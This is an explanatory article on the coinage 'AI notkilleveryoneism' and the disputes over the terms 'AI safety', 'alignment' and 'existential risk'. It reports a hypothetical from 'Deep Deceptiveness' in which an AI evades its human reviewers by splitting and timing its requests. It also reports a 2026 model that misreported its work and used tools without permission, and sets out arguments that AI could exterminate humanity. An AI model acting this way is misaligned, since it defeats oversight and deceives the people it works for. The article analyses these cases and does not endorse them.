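# "AI notkilleveryoneism": a deliberately blunt name for preventing human extinction by AI

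## What does "AI notkilleveryoneism" mean?

AI notkilleveryoneism is a half-joking name for the project of preventing advanced artificial intelligence from killing all humans. Some people also use it for the view that no other problem with AI matters as much. The word appears mostly on internet forums and social media, where some writers capitalise it as "NotKillEveryoneism" and others write "notkilleverybodyism". The first line of *Deep Deceptiveness* (So8res, 2023) describes the essay as "an attempt to gesture at a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". So8res is the username of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that also hosts the essay on its website.

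Soares put "alignment" in brackets after the new word, presumably for readers who had not met it. Alignment is an older name for the work of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals. *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, a glossary page on AISafety.info, an introductory website maintained by specialists and volunteers, lists AI notkilleveryoneism among the less common terms and explains why some people wanted a clumsier substitute. According to the entry, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have used the word "facetiously" for the project of preventing AI from exterminating humanity, because they sense that the other names tend to drift towards smaller risks. Although the wording is facetious, the people who use it are serious about the worry behind it.

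As an example of drift, AISafety.info cites a US Senate hearing in May 2023 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare". The example shows how easily a listener swaps a large risk for a familiar one. It is a weaker case for a new name, because Blumenthal thought of jobs even though Altman had described the threat in plain English, without a worn-out term.

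Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and decision theory who founded MIRI and, in 2009, the forum LessWrong, where Soares posted that essay. He and Soares also wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title is about as blunt as the word. In a *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) said MIRI was founded in 2000 and described its subject as the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. On its website, MIRI now says it does research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It adds that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved in time.

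### The parts of the word and its uses

The word "notkilleveryoneism" is the verb phrase "not kill everyone" with the suffix "-ism." With "AI" as the subject, the phrase becomes a rough sentence, "AI not kill everyone."

"Kill" restricts the harm to death, which excludes lost wages, lost privacy and, strictly, a future in which machines rule over humans but don't kill them. "Everyone" restricts it further to the death of all people, so an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but would fall outside the term. (Even people who fear an AI takeover disagree about whether the word's users really expect every last person to die.) "Not" makes the aim purely negative. People who disagree about what a good future looks like can all support it, but a machine that does nothing would also satisfy it. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* raises a similar difficulty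 about the word "safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what human minds do). The essay treats safety as a proxy for the real goal, that things go very well in the long run, and supports dropping the label if it leads researchers to settle for a safe but useless AI.

Most of the joke is in "-ism", a suffix for doctrines and practices, like pacifism, that some people hold and others reject. Hardly anyone rejects the idea that AI should not kill everyone, but the suffix makes it sound like the belief of a small sect.

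Writers use the word in several ways. Soares uses it to name a problem, or a family of problems, and his essay *Deep Deceptiveness* shows how technical these can be. The essay imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory and has been trained to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving its developers. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays, but its training keeps it from thinking about the reason, which is human review. So it translates the problem into an abstract puzzle of nodes and weighted links, as it does with any stubborn obstacle, and the block on deceptive thoughts does not operate there. The solution it finds is to send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday, which gets it past the reviewers even though no single step was deceptive. Soares calls the story implausible in its details and offers it only to show that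 useful habits of thought can combine into deception. Although nobody dies in the story, it counts as a notkilleveryoneism problem because, on Soares's view, developers who cannot solve problems of this kind cannot keep control of a much more capable system.

The word can also name a research aim, which someone can work on as others work on malaria. It can name a topic, as in the blog post *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (10 May 2023), which uses the word only in its title. And it can name a position, whose supporters are called "notkilleveryoneists". The aim and the position are easy to confuse. Almost everyone supports the aim, because almost nobody wants humanity to die. The position is that AI might actually kill everyone and that this danger ranks above the others. Many people reject one or both of these claims.

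### Why some people expect AI to kill everyone

Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its outputs score well, not by writing out its behaviour line by line. Researchers still understand only a little of what those weights do, so the worry is that a system could come out with aims that differ from the ones its makers wanted. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a very capable AI would kill people even if it were merely indifferent to them. It could put human bodies, and the things humans need to live, to other uses. Living humans are also a risk to it, because they might build a second superintelligence, and taking humans apart is probably easier than making everything robust against whatever they build next. The essay considers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows, despite being far cleverer. It replies that the number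 of horses fell steeply once people had cars, and that people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to reassemble a cow's parts into something more useful. Yudkowsky (2001) gives an older illustration in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which someone asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way.

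Each step has critics. The computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that an intelligent machine would have any built-in drive to preserve itself. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about humans who use AI to oppress and kill other humans. But people beyond MIRI and its readers now share the worry about extinction. In 2023 the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the newsletter *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence* reported that week. Franzen writes that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* used nearly the same words as the joke.

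### The older names

"Friendly AI" is the earliest of the names that Yudkowsky's circle used. In 2001 Yudkowsky defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term described behaviour and left open what inside the machine would produce it. It was also far more ambitious than AI notkilleveryoneism, where the aim is only that people survive. One of Yudkowsky's quick summaries of friendliness included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". According to AISafety.info, nobody uses the term "Friendly AI" any more.

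"AI safety" means preventing harm from AI, but the term can cover harms of very different severity. AISafety.info uses it for existential risks, while noting that it can also include self-driving car crashes and harmful text from chatbots. The site's page *What is AI safety?* adds that people occasionally say "AI existential safety" to specify risks to all of human civilisation. *AI Safety* (2023) objects to the term because it lumps together biased models, dangerous information, privacy, lost jobs and an all-powerful AI that destroys or enslaves humanity, which it describes as ranging from things already happening to science fiction. Notkilleveryoneists have a similar complaint about the term's breadth, but disagree about which of these harms is urgent.

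"AI alignment" is ambiguous in a different way. In the narrow sense, which specialists call intent alignment, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants. Others use the term for the whole problem of making powerful AI go well. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes separate words for two ideas that people conflate. "Aimability" is the technical ability to point an AI at a chosen goal, and "goalcraft" is the choice of goals that would lead to the best outcomes. In informal Twitter polls, people were about evenly split over which of the two "alignment" meant. The difference matters for extinction because solving aimability alone would not prevent a ruler who wanted humanity dead from using an AI to kill everyone.

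Insiders do not distinguish consistently between "safety" and "alignment" either. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, describes a researcher who said "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The essay suggests that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

In practice, "AI ethics" refers to the study of social harms from present systems, such as bias against marginalised groups, poor treatment of the workers who label training data, environmental damage, and artists' loss of income, although human extinction is also an ethical matter. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, writes that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety, had believed only months before that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were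 more or less synonyms. Aaronson then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Many in AI ethics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to popularise the term "existential risk", or "x-risk", which covers human extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines AI existential safety just as broadly, as concerning risks whose moral significance is comparable to or greater than that of extinction. However, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) notes that the AI researcher Andrew Critch prefers to keep "existential safety" for the preservation of existence, which is much nearer to not killing everyone. In May 2023, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* observed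 that it had suddenly become acceptable to talk about the danger, but that it still felt weird to say the stakes were higher than "merely killing all humans". The word "notkilleveryoneism" leaves out those higher stakes, which Bostrom's term includes.

### Three cases

Suppose that a company's hiring tool marks down women because it learned from past decisions that did the same. Suppose that a chatbot tells a user how to build a bomb. And suppose that an AI system seizes power and kills all humans. On the usual definitions, the names sort the cases like this:

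| Name | Biased hiring tool | Bomb instructions | AI kills all humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Yes, a standard case | Sometimes | Rarely, in practice |
| AI safety, broad sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety, extinction only | No | No | Yes |
| AI alignment (intent) | Depends what the employer wanted | Depends whose intent counts | Yes, if its operators did not want it |
| Existential risk | No | No | Yes |
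| AI notkilleveryoneism | No | No | Yes |

The cases don't sort neatly in the alignment row. The chatbot did what its user wanted but its developer had tried to prevent, so it was aligned with the user and misaligned with the developer. If the employer wanted the best candidates, the hiring tool had a small failure of intent alignment. If the employer was content to keep hiring men, the tool did as intended, and the wrong is not a failure of intent alignment. A company that says it works on alignment or safety could have any of the three cases in mind.

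The last two rows of the table are identical, but "existential risk" and "AI notkilleveryoneism" differ in a fourth case, where an AI takes lasting control of the world and keeps a few million humans alive and comfortable, with no say in anything that happens afterwards. This is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it meets the goal of AI notkilleveryoneism, read literally.

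## Who coined the word, and was the complaint behind it right?

Yudkowsky probably coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", most likely between October 2022 and January 2023. The first use has not been traced. People who mention the word's origin credit Yudkowsky but give no date, so these dates depend on a few forum posts.

### The earliest dated uses

The word was probably proposed in late 2022 or the first weeks of 2023. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, called it a "recent amusing proposal" in a comment under the forum post *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a response to Yudkowsky's challenge to readers to share their thoughts on OpenAI's plan. A list of links under *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* dates the post to 18 January 2023, so Christiano commented that day or later. It was probably not much later, because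 he says he switched to the term "AI alignment" in 2017 and had tried to use it consistently for six years.

The evidence for the other end of the range is weaker. On 7 October 2022 Soares wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* that the word "alignment" was losing its meaning and that he "may need a new one soon". Within six months he was using "notkilleveryoneism". He would probably have mentioned the joke if it had been going round among his colleagues that October, though he may not have liked it yet.

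The dates are firmer after January 2023. On 21 March 2023 MIRI published Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* on its website, with the word in the opening sentence. Eight days later *TIME* ran Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which asked for safety "in the sense of 'not killing literally everyone'". This brought the phrase, without the "-ism", to readers of a general magazine. By 10 May a blogger had used the word as a title without explaining it.

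None of this proves that Yudkowsky coined the word. AISafety.info credits "Yudkowsky and others" with using it. Christiano's comment mentions the amusing proposal and then "Eliezer's complaints about linguistic drift", which links Yudkowsky to the motive but doesn't name who coined the word. In a later forum argument about the label "doomer", one commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had led a campaign to replace both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with the new word. All three accounts are also consistent with somebody else coining the word as a joke and Yudkowsky spreading it.

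The phrase "not kill everyone" is certainly older than the word. Soares's October post quotes Yudkowsky saying that all he wants is justified cause to believe that a powerful AI will not kill literally everyone, and the coinage turned that wording into a noun.

### How "AI safety" widened

Yudkowsky's complaint about "AI safety" comes second-hand, from the same argument about "doomer". One participant said that "AI safety" now referred to a different group of people with a different political programme. When another asked who they were, someone quoted Yudkowsky as saying that the term now meant "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". The person who quoted him guessed that this meant Timnit Gebru, a well-known researcher in AI ethics, and people like her. Somebody else replied that, if so, Yudkowsky was wrong, because such work is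 usually called AI ethics.

The commenter gave no date for the remark, so it cannot show what Yudkowsky was thinking when the word appeared. It also mixes a sneer at the motives of the people who use the term with a claim about what the term covers, and only the claim is easy to check.

The fullest account of that comes from David Krueger, the former research director at the British government's AI institute who heard a colleague disown "that crazy safety stuff". He has worked on extinction risk for years and shares much of Yudkowsky's worry. In the first of two essays on these words, he writes that people concerned about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject more respectable. They widened it to include ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. The plan partly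 worked. When Krueger joined the institute, its other research director, Yarin Gal, was happy to be an AI safety researcher but did not call himself an AI *existential* safety researcher. People had popularised "AI existential safety" to undo the widening that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

If Krueger is right, nobody took "AI safety" away from the people worried about extinction. They loosened it themselves, in exchange for a hearing.

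Krueger also thinks this explains where the term "alignment" came from. In a 2023 forum discussion of terminology, he called it a rebrand. He wrote that the community had always used "AI safety" to mean existential safety, but needed a new term after its bid for mainstream acceptance led to dilution and confusion. Others in the discussion doubted this. One had the impression that "alignment" had meant existential safety from the start, perhaps unwisely, but had not replaced an earlier name.

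The dates count against Krueger's account of the word's invention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay. (Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people cited it.) Rob Bensinger of MIRI took the phrase from Russell, and a MIRI paper that used "aligned" was online by 3 January 2015. The word was therefore in print before the widening it was supposed to fix, or at about the same time.

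Yudkowsky's stated reason for preferring it was also different, and didn't concern self-driving cars or bias. On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, he objected no later than January 2017 that "AI safety" makes safety sound like an optional extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because a bridge that stays up is what they are trying to build. He thought the term "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it.

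Krueger's account of how the word spread is better supported. "Alignment" became common in 2018, when Rohin Shah started a newsletter under that name in April and the Alignment Forum opened in July. Around 2020 a forum user reported seeing Yudkowsky and Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, tell people that "AI alignment" was the preferred term. The user understood this to be because "AI safety" had come to mean other ethical and security concerns. In a 2021 PhD thesis, Krueger noted that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. So by about 2021 people were using "alignment" as the narrower word, whatever their original reasons for adopting it.

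The meaning of "AI safety" did widen, but "safety" is also an ordinary English word, and a person the police wrongly arrest because of a biased face-recognition system has a safety problem. In another forum exchange, a commenter imagined a researcher who has looked into AI risk and takes misalignment seriously, but finds the arguments that AI will cause extinction flimsy. This researcher expects harms ranging from more sexism to deaths from faulty weapons or medical diagnoses, and directs a team accordingly. Such a researcher uses the term "AI safety" sincerely and has not stolen it.

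### Whether "alignment" ever meant not killing everyone

Soares preferred "alignment" to "safety", partly because he thought people heard "safety" as a demand to take no risks. In October 2022 he wrote that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill", but he did not say what it was coming to mean. The semantic treadmill is the pattern in which people replace a word that has picked up unwanted associations, and the new word then picks up unwanted associations too.

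*S.M.A.R.T* objected more specifically to the "expansive definition" of alignment in OpenAI's document, which covered a model's failures to follow simple instructions and its toxic or biased answers. It said that "the goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone" and that nobody should dilute that focus.

Christiano answered that alignment had never meant this. He had first encountered the word in Russell's phrase "value alignment", which meant something like matching an AI's utility function (its numerical ranking of outcomes) to the values of the human race. An AI could fail at that in many ways without killing anyone. MIRI's paper defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which is also a much higher standard than leaving people alive.

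Christiano's own blog had been about "AI control", by which he meant getting an AI to try to do what you want. He changed the name in 2017 at the suggestion of Bensinger and MIRI, who proposed "alignment" as a synonym for what Bostrom called the control problem. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats this as a principal–agent problem, which arises when someone hands a task to an agent whose aims may differ from their own. A homeowner has the same kind of problem with a builder, and it is rarely deadly. Christiano then settled on his own narrow definition of alignment, which specialists now call intent alignment.

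Christiano's sharpest criticism was of Yudkowsky's definition, which he called "absolutely terrible". On Arbital, Yudkowsky had used "AI alignment" for all research on developing sufficiently advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Christiano pointed out that almost anyone who works on AI thinks their work helps to produce good outcomes. The definition would include AI ethics research if it makes the future better, and work on making AI more capable if capable systems turn out better for the world. In the later terminology discussion, he added the example of making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident. Anyone who defines a field as whatever really matters invites others to argue about what that is, and has little ground to complain if the term's meaning drifts as a result.

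Christiano concluded from this that the community had defined its terms badly and smuggled disputed factual claims into its definitions, not that outsiders had corrupted a clear term. He called not killing everyone "just a special case that you care a lot about", and said that he cared a lot about it too.

The main definitions in this dispute, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Who | What the term asked for | Which AI systems |
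|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom ("control problem") | People can control what the AI does | Superintelligence |
| November 2014 | Russell | The AI's goals match human values | Not specified |
| By January 2015 | MIRI | The AI reliably pursues beneficial goals | Smarter than human |
| By January 2017 | Yudkowsky | Running the AI produces good outcomes | "Sufficiently advanced" |
| April 2018 | Christiano | The AI tries to do what its operator wants | Any |
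| By January 2023 | OpenAI | The AI has the right values and follows human intent | Present models included |

The texts fully support Christiano on what the term required. None of the definitions mentions death. Academic usage is no narrower, since the history by Burden et al. calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity.

But the last column supports the complaint more than Christiano did. Bostrom, MIRI and Yudkowsky were all writing about machines much more capable than people, and Christiano mentions that MIRI seemed to have defined the word only for such machines. People at MIRI expected a machine like that to kill everyone if it went wrong, so for them there was little practical difference between "pursues beneficial goals" and "does not kill everyone". In 2015 nobody had to specify that the word didn't cover rude chatbots. By 2023, the kind of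 machine that the word applied to had changed. Christiano, an insider, had already dropped the restriction to very advanced AI from his own definition years before ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky's usage also moved in the opposite direction to everyone else's. In the passage that Soares quotes, he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". That is about as low as a standard can be, and much lower than the good outcomes on Arbital. He justified the lower standard by claiming that nearly all of the work lies in making extinction less than certain.

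Soares explains in his post why somebody might believe this. Following Yudkowsky, he counts an AGI as "safe" if its release is at most 50% likely to kill over a billion people. He compares the problem to building a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which is nearly as good as a perfect one because you can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. Similarly, he thinks a team that could get the risk from a very powerful and useful system down to 50% would have solved most of the alignment problem, and could lower the risk much further without much trouble.

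The analogy is loose. Majority voting works because the circuit's errors are independent and a wrong answer doesn't harm the person counting the votes, and neither is true of a first superintelligence. Soares may still be right that the skills needed for 50% are most of the skills needed for 1%. But this is a disputed forecast about engineering, and without it "alignment" and "not killing everyone" would not look like the same goal. This is the sort of claim Christiano meant when he complained about smuggling.

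### The reply, and Christiano's own record

*S.M.A.R.T* began by defending Bostrom's definition, arguing that although it mentions only harm to a project's interests, the discussion around it is plainly about existential risk and does not include things like gender bias. It then gave up its main claim, conceding that "AI alignment" had never referred *exclusively* to existential risk. It still held that talk of alignment on LessWrong had usually been about existential risk, because the people there agreed that one problem was far more central than the rest. It openly admitted that it had moved the goalpost from "alignment means existential risk" to the claim that some of what OpenAI called alignment was not alignment.

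There is decent evidence for the fallback position. In the terminology discussion, a commenter said that not killing everyone had always been the intended subject of the Alignment Forum, and offered to rename it after "AIdontkilleveryoneism". Christiano also made a partial concession there. He said that in a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky seemed to use "alignment" for an AI that is "not trying to kill you / trying to help you", or for something else about its goals. The first half of that description roughly matches Yudkowsky's worries.

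Christiano replied that the point about Bostrom proves too much. If the control problem concerns only superintelligence, then present AI has no control problem, and nobody today is researching the control problem. To avoid that conclusion, one has to count some work on present systems because it will help with future ones, and then the argument is again about whose work helps. OpenAI could make that case for its own work, and did so in its plan, which was to train models with human feedback, then use AI to help people evaluate AI, and finally have AI do the alignment research.

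But Christiano has used "alignment" less consistently than his comment suggests. In a document linked from a 2017 post, he defined AI alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is closer to Yudkowsky's sense than to the one he says he kept to for six years. When he published the narrower definition in April 2018, he added that the problem needed a name, but that he had no strong view on whether it should be "alignment". Another forum user, who had argued with him about this at length, blamed the confusion mainly on the narrower meaning. Christiano replied that MIRI had used the narrower meaning too, and that the name was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction. He later started saying "intent alignment" when he wanted to be precise.

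Bensinger, who had suggested the word to him, seems to accept that it had always been ambiguous. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes him saying that "AI alignment" is a good term for the technical side of the work but "collides with" Russell's value alignment and Christiano's intent alignment. All of this fits Christiano's diagnosis that the community, which included him, defined its terms badly.

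Christiano was "sympathetic" to the new word itself as a name for one part of AI existential safety, reducing the risk that your AI *deliberately* kills everyone. He added the word "deliberately", which would exclude a case in which a person uses an obedient AI to do the killing. He usually preferred to state the goal in a longer phrase and to keep short words like "alignment" and "robustness" for particular technical problems.

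### OpenAI and "alignment-washing"

*S.M.A.R.T* also suggested that OpenAI's alignment work might be for show, like greenwashing, and called it "alignment-washing". It said Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, was known for embracing a rival's standard, extending it, and then extinguishing the original. It suggested that OpenAI might do the same to "alignment" by stretching the term to cover problems where the company had a competitive advantage.

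There was very little evidence for this. One commenter objected that a vague plan could just as well come from people who were still working on it and wanted to share what they had. The author agreed that the charge was very speculative, and said that a substantial part of the private evidence behind it was a low opinion of OpenAI's chief executive. According to the post itself, OpenAI's plan also acknowledged existential risk, which would be strange in a text meant to make readers forget about that risk.

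OpenAI's word "alignment" did come from this community. A forum user who traced the history concluded that pretty much every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI, including its use at OpenAI, where Jan Leike's title was then alignment team lead. But OpenAI had a direct connection to the word through Christiano, who had worked there. Its definition, which emphasizes following human intent, is close to his.

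The disagreement is clearest in *S.M.A.R.T*'s example, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The post said that if the model fails to follow simple instructions, it lacks capability and is not misaligned. Christiano said that teaching a model to *understand* instructions improves its capability, but training a model that already understands them to *follow* them is alignment.

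Krueger explains the same distinction with GPT-3 in his second essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions. But if a user typed "Strawberry -> Fraise", then "Orange -> Orange", and then "Apple ->", it would probably continue with "Pomme". It could already translate, but it needed training to act as though it wanted to do what it was told. Krueger counts this training as an alignment technique, even though he thinks the word has since come to be misused. So at least part of what OpenAI called alignment was alignment by the standards of two researchers who worry about extinction.

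Krueger places the damage a little later. Once alignment techniques had turned large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, into products, AI researchers began to use "alignment" for "getting LLMs to do what we want". That is different from getting them to *want* to do what we want, since a model can fail at a task because it doesn't know how, whatever its aims. He says in the same essay that the word was already loose before it became mainstream. People in the field used it for a technical problem, for the community that worked on the problem, and for any technical work that might keep AI from destroying humanity. Krueger therefore agrees with Christiano about bad definitions, but he also believes the word was diluted.

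Krueger worries about the confusion mainly because it makes the situation look better than it is. A company that calls its model "very aligned" may mean only that the model seems well behaved to its staff. Telling whether a system is aligned is a separate problem, which he calls assurance and thinks may be much harder. Methods that work on a chatbot may fail on a system clever enough to fake good behavior during tests. Someone who hears that alignment is going well could easily think the danger of extinction is falling, when the speaker meant only that customers have fewer complaints.

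Christiano had a related worry about companies that use alignment methods to make their systems extremely cautious. In an earlier post, which Casper quotes in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, he wrote that people who find such systems annoying might come to associate the whole alignment problem with "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it. Casper did not disagree. Still, in response to *S.M.A.R.T*, Christiano called the labs' use of "alignment" "a lame thing to get angry at labs about" and said that anyone who kept using the word in their own way should expect the confusion to continue.

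## Why would a clumsy name be harder to co-opt?

One way to avoid the confusion over "alignment" is to pick a name that outsiders won't want. Whether that can work depends on why people adopt another group's name.

A researcher who tests chatbots for rude answers can truthfully say "I work on AI safety", because rudeness is a kind of harm and the word "safety" doesn't specify how bad a harm has to be. The researcher also benefits from saying it. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, whose expertise counts and who takes part in policy debates. A name that fits almost any work, brings respect and commits the speaker to nothing awkward, as "AI safety" does, will attract newcomers. Even if they are all honest, each stretches the word a little, and the next one starts from the stretched meaning.

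"Notkilleveryoneism" offers none of these attractions. It names an outcome that a chatbot's manners have no obvious bearing on. It would look silly on a business card, and a company that announced a notkilleveryoneism team would be telling its customers that its product might kill everyone. People who have been saying this for years lose little by using the word, but people who don't believe it have good reason to call their work something else. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is harder to send if you don't mean it.

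The name's literal meaning should also be stable. In a forum argument about whether to give up the word "alignment", one commenter wrote that pretty much every human in recorded history would agree on whether an AI had obeyed the rule "don't kill everyone". The rule "don't say mean things" changes quickly, and even its supporters disagree about what it forbids.

### Swapping one word in a news story

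In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, "the model had scored poorly on alignment tests". If "alignment" were replaced with "notkilleveryoneism", the sentence would mean that OpenAI can test whether a model would kill everyone, that it ran the test on a product due in ChatGPT within weeks, and that the product did badly.

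The findings don't support that. The *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) explains alignment as how well a model does what humans would like it to do. It describes two failings in GPT-6.1 Astra, neither of which is about extermination. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

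A reporter who had only the blunt word would therefore have to drop it and write "deception tests", or else explain what a dishonest office assistant has to do with human extinction. The explanation is that people who fear an AI takeover expect it to come from systems that conceal what they do and exceed their instructions, a combination Jackson calls potentially dangerous. That argument has several steps, which readers can skip when the word is "alignment". Depending on how worried they are, they can take the original sentence as news of a failed doomsday test or as news about quality control.

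Replacing "safety" with "not killing everyone" would be even more awkward for OpenAI. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. No press office would say that a model didn't quite meet the bar for not killing everyone, but the statement sounds mild when it is about safety, because the bar for safety could be set anywhere.

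The blunt name would also make progress awkward to advertise. A company can call a release its "most aligned model yet", but if it said "our least likely to kill everyone", people would ask about the earlier models. Krueger argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that no AI has ever been perfectly aligned, so the real question is how aligned is aligned enough, and nobody knows the answer. A word like "alignment" lets a company report an improvement without addressing that question.

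"Notkilleveryoneism" could replace only a small part of what "alignment" now covers. Most of what OpenAI tests for is worth testing for but isn't extinction, so people still need an ordinary word for it.

### How "AI safety" filled up

A name that is hard to co-opt is useful because names can widen in meaning, as "AI safety" has. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, a report for the news site Semafor, found that the term covered everything from human extinction to biased algorithms to image generators with too little diversity. The new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. The week of the report, a committee that advises the White House had held a panel on what the term should include, and an attendee told Albergotti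 that the industry increasingly wanted it to cover more than physical threats.

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and making sure that banks' AIs give fair loans should have different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He said most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he suspected them of broadening every term for work to prevent it "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

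The article gives no evidence for that suspicion, and self-interest is enough to explain the widening, since Albergotti says AI safety was receiving huge public and private investment. The motive still matters when choosing a name, because an embarrassing word will put off people who want a share of its good reputation but not people who want to wreck it, and might even suit the second group. If Yudkowsky guessed right, the clumsiness of "notkilleveryoneism" is a poor defence and only its literal meaning would help.

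Albergotti agreed with Yudkowsky about the terminology but shared none of his expectations. He regards today's AI as just automation. He argued that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm would do its job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. But his narrow version of AI safety included stopping criminals from making bioweapons, which is still a good deal broader than stopping AI from killing everyone.

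Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that this history was backwards. She said academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithms first and had always defined safety broadly. In her account, the British government's AI Safety Institute tried to change the meaning in 2023 by narrowing it to technical problems with future advanced systems.

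Fearnley and Habli offer a third history, in which both sides arrived late. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe how the meanings of words for harms expand. A word creeps vertically when it takes in milder cases and horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. It now also covers single incidents, shunning a colleague at work, and online abuse.

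To judge whether the meaning of "safety" has crept, Fearnley and Habli start from its definition in safety science, the engineering discipline behind the international standards for cars and industrial electronics. In that field, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that talk of safe AI has since crept vertically, to include users' moods and emotional wellbeing, and horizontally, to include systemic injustice. They also count the inclusion of existential risk as horizontal creep.

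On this account, the people who complain that others co-opted their word had themselves co-opted the engineers' word. That fits Krueger's recollection that they adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable. They chose a word that was vague enough, well regarded and free to use, as the theory predicts newcomers will.

How much this proves depends on the starting point. The paper starts from an engineering definition of "safety" and compares it with recent writing about AI. It doesn't track the phrase "AI safety" from year to year. Albergotti says that for most of the previous decade the phrase belonged to a small group who worried about catastrophe. Both claims can be true, because the paper's is about "safety" and Albergotti's is about "AI safety".

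The paper calls existential risk a new kind of harm because Bostrom's term covers more than physical harm. But death was always a core concern of safety engineering, so "not killing everyone" is much closer than "existential risk" to the old meaning of "safety", which is the paper's starting point.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. Once "safety" could mean many things, they say, developers have to state which harms they have dealt with and for whom, which is a benefit. One cost is "safetywashing", where a company presents general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with existential risk, wanted that precision without a new name. "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes," he told Albergotti.

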